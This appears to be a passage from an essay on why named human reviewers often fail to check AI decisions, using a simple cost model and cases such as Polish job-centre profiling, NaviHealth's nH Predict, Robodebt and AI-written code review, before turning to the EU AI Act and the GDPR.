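With 100 recruiters in each group, the experiment would almost certainly detect a moderate overall effect of naming (0.4 standard deviations). It would have about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of the same size between the effect of naming with an audit and the effect without one. To raise that chance to 80%, the researchers would need about 800 recruiters in total.

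## Why a named reviewer may still not check: time, authority and rewards

The recruiters in such an experiment would need enough time to review what the software sent them, and permission to change its decisions. Many workplace reviewers lack one or both. An employer can quickly attach a recruiter's name to every decision, but that doesn't give her more time to review them or change what her manager rewards.

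### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

A simple model helps to separate these obstacles. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it assumes that the recruiter cares only about her own time and her own risk. She checks an output when

p × d × t × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and t is the chance that someone would trace a missed error to the reviewer. L is the penalty she would then face, measured in the minutes of work she would give up to avoid it, and c is the time a check takes, also in minutes.

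Suppose the software is wrong 2% of the time, a check takes the reviewer five minutes and reveals 60% of errors, and being penalized for a missed error is as bad for her as losing 500 minutes. If one missed error in ten is traced to her, a check saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 500 = 0.6 minutes, so she skips it. If every missed error is traced to her, a check saves her an average of six minutes, more than the five it takes, so checking is worthwhile.

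Her name in the record does not by itself raise t to 1, because someone also has to discover the error. With these numbers, she checks only if t exceeds 0.83. An employer that never learns which rejected applicants were excellent will find it hard to raise t close to that level.

Even if naming the reviewer makes her want to check every output, she runs out of time. At five minutes each, checking 100 outputs a day takes eight hours and twenty minutes, which is more than a normal working day. If she has four hours for reviewing, she can check 48 outputs. She would then catch an average of 0.58 of the software's two daily errors, compared with 1.2 if she could check everything. A heavier penalty would not help, since she already wants to check more than she can.

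The model should also include the burden of disagreeing with the AI. Finding an error is useful to the recruiter only if she can act on it, and an override may require a written justification or annoy her manager. If each override takes her K minutes, she checks when p × d × (t × L − K) > c. Small changes are then enough to cancel the effect of perfect tracing.

| Situation | Value of one check to her | Time it takes | Does it pay? |
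|---|---|---|---|
| One missed error in ten traced to her | 0.6 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Every missed error traced to her | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Every missed error traced, software wrong only 1% of the time | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Every missed error traced, each check takes longer | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | No |
| Every missed error traced, each override costs her 100 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 5 minutes | No |

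Better software can therefore lead a fully accountable reviewer to stop checking. This is not always a mistake, because catching one error takes about 417 minutes of checking when the software is wrong 2% of the time, and about 833 minutes when it is wrong 1% of the time. But the recruiter weighs that time against her own penalty, which may be much smaller than the harm to a rejected applicant.

People are less calculating than this. Some check because they care about applicants or take pride in their work. Nobody knows p or t exactly, so people act on what they believe these values to be. Some of the lawyers who signed filings with invented cases may have believed the chance of an error was close to zero.

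### The effort of correcting an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when disagreeing with an AI takes extra work. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had chosen the figures. All participants had to mark each figure as right or wrong, and half also had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

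People who had to supply the correct figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through, as the model predicts. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject a figure, whether it was right or wrong.

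If the recruiter has to justify every override in writing, she might similarly make fewer careless overrides but also correct fewer of the software's mistakes. The requirement helps overall if the careless overrides it prevents would have done more harm than the mistakes it leaves uncorrected.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the chance of finding an error varies by type. Participants corrected 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, which they had to understand to notice the problem. These rates combine how often people looked with how often they recognised what they saw. But if a careful check reveals only 31% of a certain kind of error, even perfect tracing makes the check worth only 3.1 minutes to the recruiter in the model, less than the five minutes it takes.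 Training, unlike naming the recruiter, could raise the share of errors that a careful check reveals.

Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check less when they think errors are rare. Beck and colleagues also tried to influence that belief by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven.

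A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect either. The most accurate 10% of participants received £0.75, so the average participant could expect 7.5p, which is too little to show how people respond to serious consequences. No one in the experiment had to answer for their work, so it tested the effect of the effort needed to correct an AI, not the effect of accountability.

### Reviewing twice as much code

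Reviewers at one software company had too much to check. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by the number of "pull requests" merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 of these requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

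The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without commenting. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention. The company's records linked reviews to individual accounts the whole time, so a loss of identifiability does not explain why reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests.

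A reviewer can read carefully, find nothing wrong and approve without comment, so these figures do not prove that reviewers stopped checking. Human review also fell partly because, late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers do not seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

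Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review may have been catching little, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, had no random assignment, and did not test naming reviewers. It is good evidence that human review can decline when output grows faster than the number of reviewers, even where the records identify everyone.

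### Officials who could override but rarely did

Officials in Poland's job centres were also short of time, but they had a further reason to accept an algorithm's results. From 2014 to 2019 the algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender and disability. About 30% of people were assigned to a profile for those with serious difficulties, and job centres offered them little help.

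Polish officials could change a profile, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It also mentions insufficient training and a lack of clear guidelines on when to override.

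These officials were accountable mainly for disagreeing with the system. A supervisor could question a changed profile as the official's personal decision, but an official who accepted a wrong one had followed the system. In the model, K was high and t × L was low. When K is larger than t × L, an official is better off accepting a profile even after noticing that it is wrong. Naming the official on every decision might have made overrides even rarer by making them easier to trace.

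The low override rate doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, but an office can find a system useless without thinking it misclassifies people. The rate may also understate officials' influence on the results. They had to match each person's spoken answers to a list of set options, so they could have changed a profile without overriding it by choosing a different option.

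Practice also differed between offices. AlgorithmWatch describes areas where the computer's profile was final and others where officials treated it as one part of a wider assessment. Officials had the same software and the same formal power to override it, which suggests that local management was part of the cause. Sztandar-Sztanderska's study of the Polish system, *How Context Matters* (2025), similarly finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how officials oversaw it.

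### What 95% agreement can mean

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess a domestic violence victim's risk of further violence. EDPS cites an external audit that found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. This looks similar to the Polish figure, but it could have a different explanation.

Suppose officers change 50 of 1,000 assessments, which means they agree with the system 95% of the time. If the system was wrong in exactly those 50 cases, the officers corrected every error. If it was wrong in 200, they left at least 150 errors in place. The EDPS accepts that the agreement rate may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement is.

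Fear of blame could encourage officers to defer to the system here too. An officer who lowers a risk level and then learns of an attack has to explain a personal decision, while one who left the level alone can point to the system. But the agreement rate doesn't show that officers reasoned this way, whereas in the Polish case there were reports of why officials held back.

A blind recheck of a random sample by experienced officers, like the one a colleague could do for the recruiter, would be a better test than waiting to see what happens to the victims. If the system rates someone as high risk and the police then protect her, the absence of an attack could mean that the rating was wrong or that the protection worked.

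### Rewards for agreeing

An employer can go further than discouraging overrides and judge employees by how closely they follow the software. Reporters have accused NaviHealth, an American company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, of doing this. NaviHealth manages care for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care or other rehabilitation after leaving hospital.

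The health news site STAT investigated how NaviHealth's staff used these estimates. According to a summary of its findings by the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), the company set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. In a summary for the Online Journalism Awards, the reporters say that employees could be fired if they did not stick closely to the predictions.

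The target would leave case managers little room to depart from the algorithm's estimate. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, describe one patient's records, in which a medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days in asserting that the patient, a woman named Walter, no longer qualified for coverage. One per cent of that estimate is about four hours. The target applied to stays overall, so a case manager could in principle have given one patient longer if others left early, but few patients could have had much longer.

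In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, patients and their families allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions, whether or not a patient needed more care. The complaint adds little independent support, because it relies on STAT's reporting for the 1% target and the discipline. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage and told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit has no merit.

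The court has ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how the company oversees its use of AI, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). But it refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about employees' incentives to use the tool. The lawsuit may therefore show what the software was for, but not whether staff lost their jobs for disagreeing with it.

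If the reports are accurate, a record of who decided what would have helped the company enforce agreement with the AI. Names in a record let an employer trace both errors and disagreements with the AI to a reviewer, so their effect depends on which of these the employer looks for. NaviHealth would have seen each deviation in its own data, but it would usually have learned of a wrongful denial only if the patient appealed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to authorise care in advance in 2023. If t is 0.12 and the other numbers stay the same, a check in the model is worth 0.72 minutes.

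The complaint's much-repeated claim that the software has a 90% error rate may be misleading for a related reason. The figure comes from the share of challenged denials that reviewers reversed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to challenge a denial.

Speed targets can have a similar effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

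People may also follow their employer's interests even when no one has set them an explicit target. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The recruiter does similar work, so she could check every CV and still approve the unfair recommendations that suit her firm.

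### Who takes the blame when oversight fails

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and argued that most people cannot do what such policies expect. The policies can do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame the overseer when it fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

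The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest to a failed automated system a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little control over a system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

The first death caused by a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018, shows why blame is hard to divide. The Uber car's safety driver was watching a television show on her phone when the car hit a pedestrian. American accident investigators found that her distraction kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. The driver failed at her task, but Uber had designed a task that people do badly.

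Under the model, a crumple zone could make checking worse. If the recruiter suffers the whole penalty for a missed error, her employer has less reason to buy better software or pay for more review time. Her t and L go up while p and c stay the same. No experiment on named accountability has tested this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Defenders of named accountability can reply that this is an argument for naming someone more senior. The recruiter cannot hire a second recruiter, drop a processing target or stop using the software, but the head of her department can. Having to answer for the errors would give the head a reason to provide enough staff time for the 500 minutes of daily checking. British financial regulators can already penalise a senior manager for a breach in the part of the firm he or she runs if that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A head of department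 under a similar rule would want to be able to show that her reviewers had enough time.

The audit studies offer only weak support. An audit partner decides how much work the team does, but studies of the signing rules in Britain and the Netherlands disagree about whether audits improved. Those partners also signed their own professional opinions, while a head of department would answer for software and for other people's checks.

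She could also protect herself with little effort by making each recruiter certify every week that they had reviewed every recommendation, which would create a record and shift the blame back to them. She will also attend to whatever her own superiors measure. The software company's public target was for output, and He and colleagues recommend that firms also set targets for how much of the work people review and how thoroughly.

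The reply is therefore strongest if the senior person has to show that review works, which is close to what Green asks of government agencies. One way to show this is to plant errors. EDPS describes how airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. The recruiter's employer could plant three wrong recommendations in every 100. It would know about every one she missed, so even if it traced only a tenth of the real errors, the planted ones would add 0.03 × 0.6 × 1 × 500 = 9 minutes to the value of a check. This would give her a reason to check, but she would still need enough time to do it.

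### What EU law requires beyond a person

The EU AI Act addresses some of these obstacles. It classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

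| Why the recruiter might not check or object | What recording her name changes | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|---|
| She does not expect errors | Little | A design that helps her stay aware of automation bias |
| She would not recognise an error | Nothing | Competence, training and output she can interpret |
| She has no time | Nothing | "Necessary support", with no minimum time |
| Her manager discourages overrides | May make her overrides easier to trace | Authority, and a working way to override |
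| Her employer rewards agreement | May make agreement easier to reward | No explicit rule |

Poland's managers would have struggled to reconcile a ban on overrides with the AI Act's requirement for authority. A target like the one STAT reported at NaviHealth would be harder to judge under the Act, because a company could give its staff formal authority to disagree and still rate them on how rarely they used it. A company could also argue about whether four seconds per applicant counts as adequate support. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws for saying too little about the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

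The 2025 EDPS brief says that operators need enough time, and that they can use their authority only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. When something fails, it says, organisations should investigate why instead of scapegoating the operator. The EDPS (2026) checklist asks organisations to define oversight clearly, document it and support it with training and technical safeguards, with stricter arrangements where the risk to people is higher. The checklist is for EU institutions, so the recruiter's employer could use it but does not have to.

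Employers do not yet have to follow Article 26 either. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, already applies, and an employer cannot avoid it just by adding a reviewer. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes official guidance that a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's results without any actual influence on them. Under that guidance, if the recruiter approves every recommendation unread, the decisions are still solely automated, even though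 she signed them.
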